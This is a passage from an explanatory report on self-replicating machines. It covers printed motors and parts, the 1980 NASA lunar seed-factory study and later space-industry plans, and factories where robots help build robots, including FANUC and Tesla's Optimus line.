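|---|---|---|---|---|
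| Printed plastic parts | 60 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Motors | 4 | 1,200 | 300 | 50 |
| Rods and bearings | 16 | 1,400 | 180 | 45 |
| Electronics, sensors and wiring | 10 | 250 | 200 | 75 |
| Screws and nuts | 110 | 150 | 20 | 10 |
| Total | 200 | 4,000 | 1,700 | 200 |
| Share the printer makes | 30% | 25% | 59% | 10% |

Leaving out the screws and nuts, as the Darwin figure does, raises the printed share of parts by number from 30 to 67 per cent. Depending on the measure, then, the same printer makes between a tenth and two-thirds of itself. Printers score higher by volume than by mass because plastic is light for its size. If Snappy's bought parts are on average twice as dense as its printed ones, it prints only about 57 per cent of itself by mass.

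Mass is the useful measure of the missing parts for anyone paying to launch them into space, but cost is probably the better guide to how much difficulty remains, because the expensive parts tend to need the most specialised factories.

### Motors

After chips, motors are the most important parts for a replicator to make, because almost every tool contains them. Ellery argues that a machine able to print a complete motor system, with its sensors and electronics, could print almost any other machine, since lathes, drills and 3D printers are all arrangements of motors. This seems too strong, because a lathe also needs a rigid bed and a cutting edge harder than the metal it cuts, and a printer that works only in plastic can make neither.

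Ellery first tried a motor driven by wires of a shape-memory alloy, which contract when heated. It turned only about once per second because the wires needed time to cool. He then returned to the ordinary direct-current motor, in which current-carrying coils on a rotor push against magnets in the casing.

The motor's coils caused the most trouble. Elaskri and Ellery (2020), in *3D Printed Electric Motors as a Step Towards Self-Replicating Machines*, first printed them from plastic filament filled with copper. The printed tracks developed hot spots at 3.4 volts and 0.2 amps, and a useful motor needs considerably more power, so they switched to copper foil cut to shape by a computer-controlled craft cutter.

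Five years later the group reported a working motor in *Experiments in 3D Printing Electric Motors* (Ellery, Elaskri and colleagues, 2025) and counted every part as printed. The group made the rotor, shaft, bearings and bolts on a cheap commercial printer based on a RepRap design, using plastic containing iron powder for the rotor. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States printed the magnets from a neodymium alloy in nylon. The team cut the coils from foil, then wound them and assembled the motor by hand. The motor reached 700 revolutions per minute, but Ellery and colleagues call it too weak for practical use.

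They explain the weakness with the standard formula for torque:

τ ∝ n × B × A × i

where n is the number of turns in the coil, B the magnetic field, A the area of the coil and i the current. Thin foil broke when they wound it, so they used ribbons five millimetres wide, and only 17 turns fitted on each pole. One of their earlier rotors had 95 turns of ordinary wire. With everything else equal, 17 turns give 18 per cent as much torque. The team then built a copy of a commercial motor with printed magnets and a printed rotor but ordinary wire, and it ran at 54 per cent of the original's speed. So the printed magnetic parts are mediocre but usable, and the coils are what ruin the fully printed version.

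The motor also illustrates the fixed point problem. Making it took three printing methods, a large machine at Oak Ridge, a magnetising coil powered by a bank of capacitors, and a bought roll of copper foil. A replicator that relied on this motor would have to copy all of that equipment too.

*Fully 3D-Printed Electric Motor Manufactured via Multi-Modal, Multi Material Extrusion* (Cañada, Bigelow and Velásquez-García, 2026) describes work at MIT that came much closer to using a single machine. The team fitted a commercial printer with four extruders that together handle five materials: an insulator, a conductive ink, a flexible plastic, and two magnetic composites, one for permanent magnets and one for the cores of the coils. MIT News' *3D-printing platform rapidly produces complex electric machines* gives a printing time of about three hours and a materials cost of about 50 cents. Empiriko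 Corporation and the La Caixa Foundation paid for part of the work.

The team still had to assemble the printed pieces and magnetise the magnets. The motor moves back and forth instead of spinning, and travels at most 318 micrometres, about a third of a millimetre. That compares well with some other small actuators, according to MIT News, but the axis of a desktop printer has to travel about 20 centimetres. The researchers want to print a rotary motor next.

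Both groups describe their motor as the first to be fully printed. MIT's claim is stronger on method because its printer extruded the coils through a nozzle. Ellery's motor is closer to what a printer would need because it turns continuously, but neither motor could yet drive the machine that made it.

3D printing can already improve individual parts of an electric motor. In August 2026, *3D-printed motor delivers more torque than expected*, in Drives & Controls, reported on a prototype from the University of Sheffield and the University of Wisconsin-Madison. The team printed the stator, the stationary part that holds the coils, from a high-silicon steel in under 20 hours, but the coils still have to be added separately.

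### Bearings, wiring, sensors and batteries

Designers have made the most progress on bearings by removing them from their machines, and Snappy uses just one. Ellery's 2025 motor ran on plastic bearings, although he had found earlier that the rough layers of printed parts create a lot of friction. A flexure, a thin strip that bends where a hinge would turn, may be a better substitute. It has almost no friction and can survive thousands, sometimes millions, of movements, but it can't spin.

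Printed wiring handles signals better than power. In 2009, RepRap users made circuit boards automatically with a head that laid down solder as well as plastic, and conductive inks now carry signals well enough. Carrying power is harder, as the overheated copper filament showed. Ellery and colleagues suggest that a replicator should simply make wire as factories do, by drawing metal through a die. Before the MIT motor, Velásquez-García's laboratory printed coils that carried twice the current of other printed devices and produced three times the magnetic field, MIT News reported in 2024.

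Some sensors can already be printed. Ellery and colleagues describe other laboratories' printed layers of piezoelectric material, which produces a voltage when pressed, and a combined printing system that can put simple sensors and circuits inside an object. In their own experiments, they still used a bought magnetic sensor to time the pulses in one motor.

Batteries get the least attention in this work, perhaps because a desktop printer runs from a wall socket. Laboratories have printed capacitors, but these hold far less energy for their weight than batteries. A mobile robot that can print all its parts except the battery would still need somebody to supply a battery for each copy.

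### Thirteen kinds of part

A designer can build a self-replicating machine from very few types of part, so that it doesn't have to make thousands of different ones. Zuse planned to do this, and Langford, Ghassaei and colleagues at MIT's Center for Bits and Atoms worked out the idea in more detail in *Hierarchical Assembly of a Self-Replicating Spacecraft* (2017), with support from NASA, the National Science Foundation and the US Army's research office. They chose 13 types of part, each about five millimetres long, and compared them to the amino acids from which living things build proteins.

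Six of the 13 part types are mechanical, such as rigid pieces and pieces with one or two flexure hinges. Two route electricity, and two are transistors, which switch it. The last three are a magnet and two kinds of coil, which together make a motor that moves in a straight line. All the parts press together through the same slots, and a machine can pull them apart and reuse them.

The team used these parts to design an assembler that walks over a structure, grips new parts and pushes them into place. It would need about 2,000 parts: 900 for the mechanisms, 200 for the motors and 900 for the electronics. A satellite the size of a large loaf of bread could carry one assembler and about 266,000 spare parts, enough to build about 133 more.

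Most of Langford and colleagues' assembler design exists only on paper and in simulation. They built an enlarged linkage from 48 parts, which moved 50 millimetres, and made logic circuits from small parts, but no assembler has assembled another. They also assume a supply of finished parts. They bought the transistors and soldered them on by hand.

This is still an advance on modules that each contain a motor and a computer. A factory that has to make only 13 types of part, most of them by stamping and laminating thin sheets, has far fewer tools to copy. An earlier constructor by Matthew Moses, Chirikjian and colleagues used 18 types of part and could assemble some of its own subsystems, but Langford and colleagues point out that those parts included conventional motors and processors.

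### A formula for the degree of self-replication

Kiju Lee, Moses and Chirikjian proposed a score that rewards this kind of design. Jones and Straub (2017), in *Concepts for 3D Printing-Based Self-Replicating Robot Command and Coordination Techniques*, give it as:

D = (C_min / C_max) × (C_total / C_ave) × (1 / C_ave)

C is the complexity of a module. C_min and C_max are the complexities of the simplest and most complex modules, C_ave is the average, and C_total is the sum. In *Robotic self-replication*, Lee and Chirikjian had measured complexity by counting the active elements in each subsystem and the connections between subsystems.

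The first factor falls when one module is much more complicated than the rest. The second is simply the number of modules, and the third falls as the average module becomes more complex. Take three robots with a total complexity of 40:

- Four modules of complexity 10 give D = 1 × 4 × 1/10 = 0.4.
- Twenty parts of complexity 2 give D = 1 × 20 × 1/2 = 10.
- Nineteen parts of complexity 1 and a processor of complexity 21 give D = 1/21 × 20 × 1/2 ≈ 0.48.

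When all n parts are equally complex, the formula reduces to D = n²/C_total, so splitting the same robot into five times as many parts raises the score 25-fold. Including a single processor removes nearly all of that gain. The formula therefore penalizes the overly capable parts that von Neumann warned about, and measures how much of the robot's complexity comes from assembling it.

However, the score D doesn't depend on who made the parts. A robot that joins a thousand bought pieces can score far higher than one that casts and machines ten of its own. The formula also leaves out materials, energy, speed, human help and the number of generations. The score depends heavily on the counting rule, because an engineer can count a microcontroller as one element or count every transistor inside it. Doubling every complexity figure halves D without any change to the robot. The score is useful for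 little beyond comparing two assembly robots under the same rule.

Lee, Moses and Chirikjian treat the difficulty of the task separately, using entropy to measure how disordered the supplied parts are. Chirikjian's *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (2022) extends this to how symmetrical parts, and surroundings that restrict their movement, make assembly easier. A square peg, for example, fits its hole in four orientations.

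### Why chips remain vitamin parts

Ellery's group once made motor coils with a simple version of the process that chip factories use. They coated a copper-covered board with a light-sensitive film, shone ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, washed away the exposed film and dissolved the copper underneath. The remaining copper tracks were a millimetre wide.

A chip factory repeats this kind of cycle dozens of times on one silicon wafer, with features tens of thousands of times narrower. Each layer has to line up with the one below. Between cycles, other machines deposit thin films and implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts. The factory also needs extremely pure silicon, a large stock of chemicals, and air almost free of dust, since one speck can ruin a circuit. Ellery counted about 30 physical and chemical processes and put the cost of a factory at around $10 billion, which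 he considers "totally infeasible" for a self-replicating system.

The machines in the factory contain chips themselves, so a system that leaves out any of these machines can't make all its own parts. Freitas and Merkle estimate that chip-making equipment weighs roughly 35,000 times as much as the chips it makes in one production cycle. They argue that this obstacle applies only to large machines, because a molecular-scale arm that the engineer Eric Drexler designed, but nobody has built, would weigh only about 50 times as much as one of its own parts.

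Printing could supply some of the electronics. Cañada Pérez-Sala's *Additive Manufacturing of Electrical Machines and Electronic Devices* notes that laboratories have printed resistors, capacitors, inductors and even transistors. But modern processors contain billions of transistors, and a printer that made one every second would need more than 30 years to make a billion. Langford's design has only 900 electronic parts. Even if all of them were transistors, it would have fewer than half of the 2,300 in Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971. It could switch its motors, but it would need a computer made elsewhere.

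Ellery prefers older technology, and considers mechanical computers, electromagnetic relays and vacuum tubes. A vacuum tube needs metal, glass and a good vacuum, and one type of metal printer already fires electrons much as a tube does. He accepts that this choice rules out present-day computers and software. A machine controlled by vacuum tubes might follow a fixed building plan, but it could not run a modern AI model, so an AI in charge of it would have to send commands from elsewhere.

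Jones and Straub expect the supply of processors to limit how many robots a replicating system can produce, at least in the short term, because each robot needs at least one. But processors weigh only a few grams each, so most plans for complete self-copying factories import them and focus on making the heavy parts from local rock.

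## Plans for factories that copy themselves from raw materials

A factory that starts from rock has to dig up and refine its own materials, which none of the laboratory replicators attempted. Governments have paid for studies of such factories since the 1970s. Japan's industry ministry sponsored a study in 1973–76 (Freitas and Zachary, 1981). The planners imagined a plant where ten people would do the work of about 750 and make some 2,000 different parts, and they listed "self-reproduction" among its future abilities. The seven-year, 12-billion-yen (about $57 million) programme that followed aimed only at flexible manufacturing.

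In the summer of 1980, a NASA team at the University of Santa Clara in California spent ten weeks on a far more detailed design for a factory on the Moon. The factory would grow from a seed factory, a small first set of machines sent from Earth.

### The hundred-tonne seed

*Advanced automation for space missions* describes a 100-tonne seed factory that would unpack into a disc 120 metres across and run on about 1.7 megawatts. In one working year it would make 100 tonnes of its own components, enough for a complete copy.

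The mass and the replication time were assumptions, which the team then tried to justify. A hundred tonnes was roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed, and Robert Frosch, a former head of NASA, had already used the figure in public. The team called its one-year replication time a "strawman". It then estimated what each group of machines would weigh:

| Part of the seed | Mass (tonnes) | Job |
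|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant | 15.3–76.4 | Turns soil into metals, glass and chemicals |
| Solar canopy | 22 | Supplies electricity |
| Five paving robots | 12 | Melt soil into basalt slabs with focused sunlight |
| Mining robots | 4.4 | Dig, haul, level the ground and tow |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4 | Install new machines and mend old ones |
| Casting and laser machines | 0.1–20.4 | Make parts |
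| Central computer | 2.2 | Directs the other machines |
| Assembly robots, warehouse and carts | 2.1–3.2 | Store parts and put them together |
| Radio beacons | 1 | Show the robots where they are |
| Total | 63–146 | |

The estimated range for the total includes 100 tonnes, so the team considered the design "at least tentatively" feasible, though it called its numbers crude. At the upper end of the range, a seed that made 100 tonnes a year would need almost a year and a half to copy itself. The total leaves out the equipment for making electronics, which is estimated at three tonnes in one part of the study and seven in another. Both figures look very optimistic compared with the chip factories that Ellery ruled out for a self-replicating system.

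The power estimates vary even more, from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts. The solar canopy, a roof three or four metres above the ground, covers the whole disc. If its cells convert 15 per cent of the sunlight, as the team assumed for another design, it would supply about 2.3 megawatts with the Sun directly overhead. That is enough for the nominal load but only a fifth of the highest estimate.

The study's growth table allows two calendar years for each working year, presumably because a solar-powered factory stands idle through the two-week lunar night. The seed would therefore take closer to two years than one to replicate. Before it can begin, the robots need another working year to pave the site and unpack.

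A computer at the centre of the disc would run the factory. The team estimated that it would need 272 billion bits of memory, or 34 gigabytes, which is less than many phones hold now. Software was the harder problem, and the team expected the necessary machine intelligence to take another two or three decades. It tried to avoid the need for computer vision by having the robots navigate with radio beacons. NASA's abstract for the chapter, *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), describes the factory as "remotely controlled", although the team concentrated on a fully autonomous version because it was more challenging. The team noted that operators on Earth could also control the machines remotely, in which case the factory would copy its own hardware but depend on people to control it.

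The same study includes a second design, by Georg von Tiesenhausen and Wesley Darbro, for a much larger factory with a solar power station of tens of gigawatts. Each factory builds three copies of itself, then switches to making products. After three generations there are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 factories.

### From soil to parts

The 100-tonne seed turns lunar soil into new machines as follows:

1. Mining robots strip a ring-shaped pit around the factory and tip the soil into hoppers.
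2. Magnets pull out the free iron, about half a per cent of the soil by weight. An electric field then separates the other minerals, which float as a fine powder in liquid.
3. Hydrofluoric acid breaks down the minerals. The silicon leaves as a gas, and the plant separates the remaining salts of aluminium, iron, magnesium, calcium and titanium.
4. Sodium reduces the salts to pure metal. The plant recovers the sodium and acid and uses them again.
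5. A casting robot makes moulds, which other machines fill with molten metal or basalt. A laser trims parts that must fit closely.
6. Robots assemble and inspect the new machines, then install them at the edge of the factory.
7. Mining robots return the waste to the pit. Paving robots can later cover the filled ground, which gives the factory room to expand.

Hydrofluoric acid also attacks ordinary pipes and tanks. The appendix on this plant, *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, suggests making them from special carbon steels, which form a protective layer of iron fluoride, or lining them with wax or plastic.

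The amount of soil depends on which elements the machines contain. For each element n, the team calculated an extraction ratio, the kilograms of soil needed for one kilogram of finished machine:

Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ × Iₙ)

Oₙ is the element's share of the machine, Iₙ is its share of the soil, and Eₙ is the fraction the plant recovers, which the team set at 93 per cent. Lunar soil in the dark plains is 13.2 per cent iron, so a machine that is half iron needs about 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine to supply its iron. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million of the soil, so a machine that is just 1 per cent copper needs about 750 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine to supply its copper. The same soil passes through every extraction step, so the element that requires the most soil determines how much the robots must dig. NASA's design uses no copper, and its wires are aluminium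 insulated with spun basalt.

A factory that used all 84 elements found in American industry would need 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. The team cut the list to 18 elements, which lowered the requirement to 45 kilograms. It used 40 kilograms in its detailed estimates, so a 100-tonne copy would need 4,000 tonnes of soil, most of which would go back into the pit.

The last few per cent of materials closure are the most expensive to achieve. Even the 84-element factory could get more than 90 per cent of its material, by weight, from no more than 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of material. The team therefore thought it might be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95 per cent and import the rest as vitamin parts, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Every 100-tonne copy would then need 5 to 10 tonnes from Earth, and the shipments would have to double whenever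 the number of factories doubled.

### Hydrogen is the scarce element

*LMF Chemical Processing Sector* describes hydrogen as "the only critical element". Later summaries often name chlorine as the element that limits the factory's growth, but the team judged the supply of chlorine sufficient. The 4,000 tonnes of soil contain about 80 kilograms of it. Making the boron for the electronics ties up 6.6 kilograms at a time, which the plant recycles, and the rest can go into a drying agent that the plant reuses after heating.

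The same soil contains about 200 kilograms of hydrogen. The plant needs hydrogen for water, ammonia and several acids, and the team allowed 5 per cent for leaks and other losses. The budget adds up to exactly 100 per cent, apparently because the team filled in water last and gave it the remaining 38.95 per cent. The hydrogen could be enough, but the budget leaves no reserve, and the team warned that a major leak could seriously endanger the whole system.

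Importing hydrogen would be a simple solution, since 200 kilograms is only 0.2 per cent of the mass of a copy. The Moon may also have a better source than the team knew about. In 2009 NASA crashed a rocket stage into a permanently dark crater near the lunar south pole and found that water made up about 5.6 per cent of the material thrown up by the impact. At that concentration, 32 tonnes of soil would contain 200 kilograms of hydrogen. But the crater floor gets no sunlight, so a solar-powered factory would have to be built elsewhere and the ice transported to it.

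### Why the factory stayed on paper

The study makes a better case for materials closure than for parts closure. To prove parts closure, the team would have had to list every screw, spring and washer in the seed and match each one to a machine that could make it. The team estimated that this would take tens of thousands of hours even for a simple system, so it argued only that parts closure was plausible.

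The team proposed to settle the matter by experiment, in four phases:

- **Phase A:** a robot assembles a copy from supplied parts and gives it a copy of its own program, and the copy then does the same.
- **Phase B:** the robot also assembles other useful products.
- **Phase C:** people supply only metal bars, sheets and ingots, so the system has to make its own parts and the machines that make them.
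- **Phase D:** people supply only ore and soil.

More than four decades later, nobody has fully completed Phase A. The Johns Hopkins vehicle of 2003 came closest, but it never copied its own program. MIT's robots have completed a small part of Phase B with their beam, and printed motors are an early contribution to Phase C.

W. E. Bradley suggested a different approach in an appendix, starting with a small workshop run by people. He argued that a lathe couldn't simply be programmed to reproduce itself, because it also needs a motor, a tool grinder and much else. But he had visited a machinery company in Muncy, Pennsylvania, whose workshops could nearly duplicate themselves with human help. He proposed to design a small workshop, prove that people could use it to make another, and then replace the people with "factons", mobile robots that would operate the same tools. The workshop would make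 most of the factons' parts, but their chips would still come from outside.

In *Conclusions and Recommendations*, the team urged NASA to start a laboratory demonstration immediately and to have a lunar factory working early in the 21st century. The team also worried that such a system might reprogram itself, and it asked for studies of the social, political and military consequences. NASA did not build the factory or set up the four-phase programme.

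### Machines for the sea and the desert

Proposals for self-replicating machines on Earth came before the plan for a lunar factory. In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore suggested "artificial living plants" that would float in the sea, build copies of themselves from the minerals in it, and swim to a factory for harvesting. *Advanced automation for space missions* says gold would be a poor product for them to carry, because machines that multiplied exponentially would soon make it nearly worthless. The NASA team preferred fresh water, and thought countries would need international controls to divide up the areas for production and harvesting.

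The physicist Freeman Dyson imagined a self-replicating machine for the desert that builds itself mostly from the silicon and aluminium in ordinary rock and produces electricity from sunlight. In his scenario, Congress allows it to multiply across the western United States after a bitter debate, provided that each machine keeps a record of the original landscape and restores it if the site is abandoned.

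In 1995 Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt turned Dyson's story into an engineering outline. Los Alamos National Laboratory, where Lackner worked, also issued it as a report. In their design, robots 10 to 30 centimetres long, named auxons after the Greek for "to grow", travel on a grid of electrified ceramic tracks between fixed manufacturing equipment and fields of solar cells. The system heats desert topsoil with carbon to extract ten common elements: sodium, iron, magnesium, silicon, calcium, titanium, aluminium, carbon, oxygen and hydrogen.

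This list is shorter than NASA's 18, and it avoids hydrofluoric acid. It also omits boron and phosphorus, which NASA's design needed in small amounts to make silicon work in electronics. The auxons would need imported additives or substitutes before they could make ordinary solar cells. Lackner and Wendt did not build the machines. They also did not work out everything the system would need, so their outline gives less information about closure than NASA's does.

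### Four grants and a staged plan

NASA returned to the subject in 2002 and 2003, when its Institute for Advanced Concepts, which funded speculative research, gave out four first-stage grants related to self-replication. They produced mostly studies:

- Gregory Chirikjian at Johns Hopkins designed another lunar factory.
- Hod Lipson at Cornell studied machines that extend themselves. His group showed its self-copying cubes two years later.
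- Tihamer Toth-Fejel at General Dynamics modelled a replicator made of many simple cells and concluded that developing it would be about as complex as developing a Pentium 4 processor.
- Paul Todd at Space Hardware Optimization Technology worked on "robotic lunar ecopoiesis". Ecopoiesis means starting an ecosystem on a lifeless world, so the reproduction here was largely a matter for living things.

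Freitas and Merkle note that Chirikjian's factory comes closest to the 1980 study. The finished site would cover about a square kilometre and include electromagnetic guns to launch materials into orbit or send new factories to distant parts of the Moon. According to the description that Freitas and Merkle quote, the first shipment would weigh only 5 to 10 tonnes and consist of two robots, a small furnace, moulds, mirrors and solar panels. The shipment can be this light because people on Earth would direct the construction, which relaxes the requirement for control closure.

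In 2012 Philip Metzger and three NASA colleagues proposed starting with machines that can't copy themselves. Operators on Earth would control the machines and send up whatever they can't make. Each generation of equipment would make a larger share of the next, until the industry needed neither the shipments nor the operators. NASA's 1980 team wanted close to full closure in the first load, whereas Metzger's plan would reach it after 20 to 40 years.

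In the smallest version, rockets land 12 tonnes over about 20 years, and the industry grows to 156 tonnes with 60 humanoid robots. If they land 41 tonnes to speed up manufacturing, it could reach 40,000 tonnes with as many as 100,000 robots. Landing about three and a half times as much cargo yields roughly 250 times as much industry. These results show how heavily the outcome depends on manufacturing speed in the early years, but they vary too much to be of much use as a forecast. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017), a posted version of the plan, finds that most of the technical progress still needed is in robot automation and 3D printing.

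Thomas Kalil, a science and technology official at the White House, posted an interview with Metzger on its blog in 2014 and invited the public to suggest how government, companies and others could help. The request was not part of a funded programme. In 2016 Metzger proposed that astronauts at a lunar outpost could start the industry over several decades. He estimated that this would cost about a third of the space budgets of the countries behind the International Space Station, including the cost of the outpost.

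Engineers are still refining designs for the seed. *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration* (2024) proposes launching 10 tonnes of machinery, letting it grow to 100 tonnes, and only then having it replicate. *Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines* (2024) starts from a list of materials available on the Moon and designs the machine around them, with 3D printing for its main components. The economic argument has changed little since 1980. Ellery compares self-replication with a proposed spaceplane that might cut launch costs by about 90 per cent, and argues that the gain from exponential growth would be far larger. That is true if closure is nearly complete, but if 5 to 10 per cent of the mass must be imported, the saving on mass is only ten- to twentyfold, compared with the tenfold saving from a 90 per cent cut in launch costs.

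### Probes that build more probes

A self-replicating space probe, often called a von Neumann probe, would travel to another star, build copies of itself from material there, and send them on to other stars. Von Neumann wrote about the logic of replication but did not design any spacecraft.

Robert Freitas, who co-edited the NASA study, published a design for such a probe in 1980, with a seed weighing 433 tonnes. *LMF Chemical Processing Sector* cites a factory from the same paper as an example of excessive complexity. That factory would extract all 84 industrial elements from asteroid material, which would take 26,800 kilograms of rock per kilogram of machine and 500 years per copy. The lunar factory could avoid most of this by using fewer elements and importing a few parts. A probe at another star can't wait for vitamin parts from Earth, so it would need full closure, including control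 closure. It is the hardest kind of self-replicating machine to build, and Freitas's design has not been built.

### What space agencies are paying for

The agencies' current work covers several separate steps that a lunar factory would need:

| Programme | State of the work | Step |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's IPEx excavator | Robot tested on Earth, designed to dig up to 10 tonnes in one lunar day | Mining |
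| Blue Origin's Blue Alchemist, with nearly $35 million from NASA in 2023 | Solar cells made on Earth from simulated lunar soil | Refining and part-making |
| Construction printing by the Texas company ICON, with $57.2 million from NASA up to 2028 | Development and tests on Earth | Building roads, landing pads and shelters |
| NASA's ARMADAS | Robots that joined hundreds of identical blocks into a shelter frame in just over 100 hours | Assembly |
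| DARPA's NOM4D | Laboratory work, with tests in orbit planned for 2026 | Building large structures in space from materials brought from Earth |
| Oxygen extraction at the European Space Agency (ESA) | Prototype plant opened in the Netherlands in 2020, which also leaves metal | Refining |
| China's work on lunar bricks | Samples sent to the Tiangong space station in 2024, and a solar-powered brick-maker shown in 2025 | Construction |

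None of these programmes is meant to achieve replication. ARMADAS is the closest in form, since its robots walk over a structure and add blocks, much like MIT's, but people supply both the blocks and the robots. China also plans to test construction with lunar soil on its Chang'e-8 mission around the end of the decade, but this too would make bricks without making the machines that produce them. Of the projects DARPA has funded, Columbia's rods came closest to replication.

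The programmes allow a rough check on the 1980 figures. Digging 4,000 tonnes of soil over two calendar years means digging about 160 tonnes per lunar day. Sixteen excavators like IPEx could do that if they lasted, and each weighs far less than the mining robots in NASA's seed. Digging is therefore probably one of the easier steps. No agency has shown a plant that turns the soil into finished motors and bearings, let alone into another plant.

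### SpaceX's stated plans

In February 2026, Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, claimed that Optimus, the humanoid robot made by his car company Tesla, would be the first von Neumann machine. In June he presented a vision of a self-replicating SpaceX spacecraft, according to The News International's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX vision for self-replicating spacecraft ‘Von Neumann probe’* (2026). SpaceX has shown no hardware for the probe.

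In August Musk told investors about factories on the Moon, which would make satellites, according to Kovac's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*. 蕃新聞's *馬斯克構想派遣機器人登月建造工廠* (2026), from a Taiwanese news site, reports that autonomous robots would go first to assemble and repair equipment, process local resources and build the factories. People would follow once the factories were running. The robots might also help build a solar-powered mass driver, which launches cargo from the surface without rockets. Musk conceded that the idea sounds crazy now, but *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon* quotes him as saying, "It's going to happen".

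This plan is less ambitious than the probe in one respect, because the reported plan requires the factory to make satellites but not to replicate by making another factory. SpaceX has published no schedule, budget or mission design for it, so it isn't a funded programme yet. The company has money to spend, but 蕃新聞 reports that about $16 billion of its $18.4 billion capital spending in the second quarter of 2026 went on computing for AI.

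Musk's robots would do much the same job as Bradley's factons, which were also meant to replace human workers and help make more of their own kind. Bradley wanted to show first that the workshop worked with human operators. On the Moon, a robot that jammed a machine would have to clear it with no technician nearby, so it makes sense to find out on Earth how much factory work robots can do.

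## Factories where robots help build robots

Robots have helped build other robots since the early 1980s. In September and October 2026, two makers of humanoid robots, XPeng in China and Tesla in California, announced that they had started new production lines, and headlines about "robots building robots" have become common. The phrase usually refers to final assembly, a late step in a long production process, and the robots on the line may not be the same kind as the ones they build.

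### From the mine to the test stand

A humanoid robot consists mainly of actuators, the motorised joints that move its limbs, on a metal frame with a battery and a computer. Each actuator typically contains a motor, a gearbox, bearings, a position sensor and some electronics. Making a humanoid takes roughly these steps:

| Step | What happens | Who or what does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining | Mines and chemical plants supply iron, aluminium, copper, lithium and rare earths | People with heavy machinery; some large mines run driverless trucks |
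| Metals and magnets | Mills roll steel and draw copper wire; furnaces bake rare-earth powder into magnets | Single-purpose machines with human operators |
| Chips and circuit boards | Chip plants make processors; other factories solder them to boards | Mostly automatic equipment, which engineers maintain |
| Motors | Winding machines form the coils, and the magnets go in | Single-purpose machines and people |
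| Gearboxes | Machine tools cut the teeth, furnaces harden them and grinders finish them | Machine tools, which robot arms often load |
| Actuators and hands | Motors, gears, sensors and cables come together | People, with some robot arms |
| Final assembly | Limbs, battery, computer, hands and covers go onto the frame | Robot arms and people |
| Testing | Technicians load software, calibrate the joints and make the robot walk | Test software, and people who find and mend faults |

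Robots, in the ordinary sense of arms or mobile machines that a company can reprogram for a new job, do a substantial share of the work in only a few of these steps. Most of the other automation comes from single-purpose machines such as coil winders, which a skilful humanoid could load but not replace.

Final assembly may account for only a small share of the human work needed to build a robot, as a rough calculation illustrates. Elon Musk has said that Tesla's Optimus should cost about $20,000 to make once the company builds a million a year. If half of that goes to wages across the supply chain, at an average of $20 an hour, each robot takes 500 hours of human work. If final assembly takes 50 of those hours, automating 80 per cent of it saves 40 hours, and people still do the other 460.

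### Arms that make arms

The Japanese company FANUC, which makes industrial robots and electronic controllers for machine tools, opened a plant near Mount Fuji in the early 1980s. Robots there loaded machine tools through the night with hardly anyone in the building, and people assembled the new robots during the day. In 2003, the American magazine Business 2.0 reported that robots were also assembling robots there. They built about 50 every 24 hours and could run unsupervised for up to 30 days.

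At 50 robots a day, a line produces 1,500 robots in 30 days and uses 1,500 sets of parts. FANUC makes its own motors and controllers but buys chips and precision gearboxes from other companies. Like the robots at Johns Hopkins and Cornell, its arms depend on a stock of parts that others must refill, though on a far larger scale.

FANUC is still a stronger case of robots building robots than any of the humanoid factories, because its arms build other FANUC arms and the line would stop without them. But robots have had this role for over four decades without runaway growth. FANUC, which made its millionth robot in 2023, builds as many as its customers order.

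An industrial arm is also much easier to build than a humanoid. It typically has six joints and no fingers, and it is bolted to the floor. XPeng's humanoid, IRON, has 76 degrees of freedom, or independent movements, 42 of them in its hands.

### Tesla's line in Fremont

Musk announced the humanoid robot Optimus in 2021, and Tesla showed a working prototype the next year (Gil, 2026, *Tesla Wants to Build 20,000 Optimus Robots a Week*). In early May 2026, Tesla stopped making its Model S and Model X cars in Fremont, California. It then removed the old production lines and began construction there for Optimus, according to its second-quarter filing.

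The best output figures for Tesla's Optimus robots come from unnamed people quoted in The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) relays their figures of a few dozen robots a week in the spring and several hundred a week in August. Managers want more than 1,000 a week by the end of 2026.

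On 21 October Tesla announced that production had begun on its high-volume line. The company's quarterly report describes the robots from this line as its first production-quality robots (quoted in 胡, 2026, *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*). The report gave no figures for output, orders or revenue (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*).

Tesla designed the line to build a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week, and Musk told investors that most of it was in place. According to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, Musk expects to need at least another year to reach that rate. That makes 20,000 a week a target for the end of 2027 at the earliest, and output in August was around 2 per cent of that figure. A second plant, under construction in Texas, has a long-term design capacity of ten million robots a year.

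Tesla's record is a reason to discount the dates. It set an internal goal of 5,000 Optimus robots for 2025 and made only hundreds, Quartz reports. It was also supposed to be making 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by December 2017 but reached that rate in the summer of 2018, according to Fortune (2026). That delay was only about half a year, but Tesla could buy many of the car's parts from an established industry.

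Tesla uses most of the finished robots for testing, training and collecting data rather than for production-line work. The few in its factories do specific, pre-programmed tasks in supervised areas. None of these reports describes an Optimus that assembles other Optimus robots. The Optimus production line depends on conventional automation and on people, including former Model S and Model X workers and dozens more from the Model Y. Tesla has not published how many people work on the line or what share of the tasks they do.

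The automation also has problems, such as parts that arrive out of alignment. Musk often says that about 10,000 things have to go right in an Optimus. If this means 10,000 parts, and each independently had a one in 10,000 chance of a fault, only 37 per cent of robots would leave the line without a fault. To raise that to 90 per cent, Tesla would need to cut the fault rate per part to about one in 100,000. Until then, it needs plenty of people to find and fix faults.

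The hands are the hardest part to get right. Their fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects and tough enough for constant use. An Optimus engineer told investors that the custom gears still raised concerns about reliability. Musk also wants to be sure the robot won't wear out after a month.

### XPeng, Agile Robots and Figure

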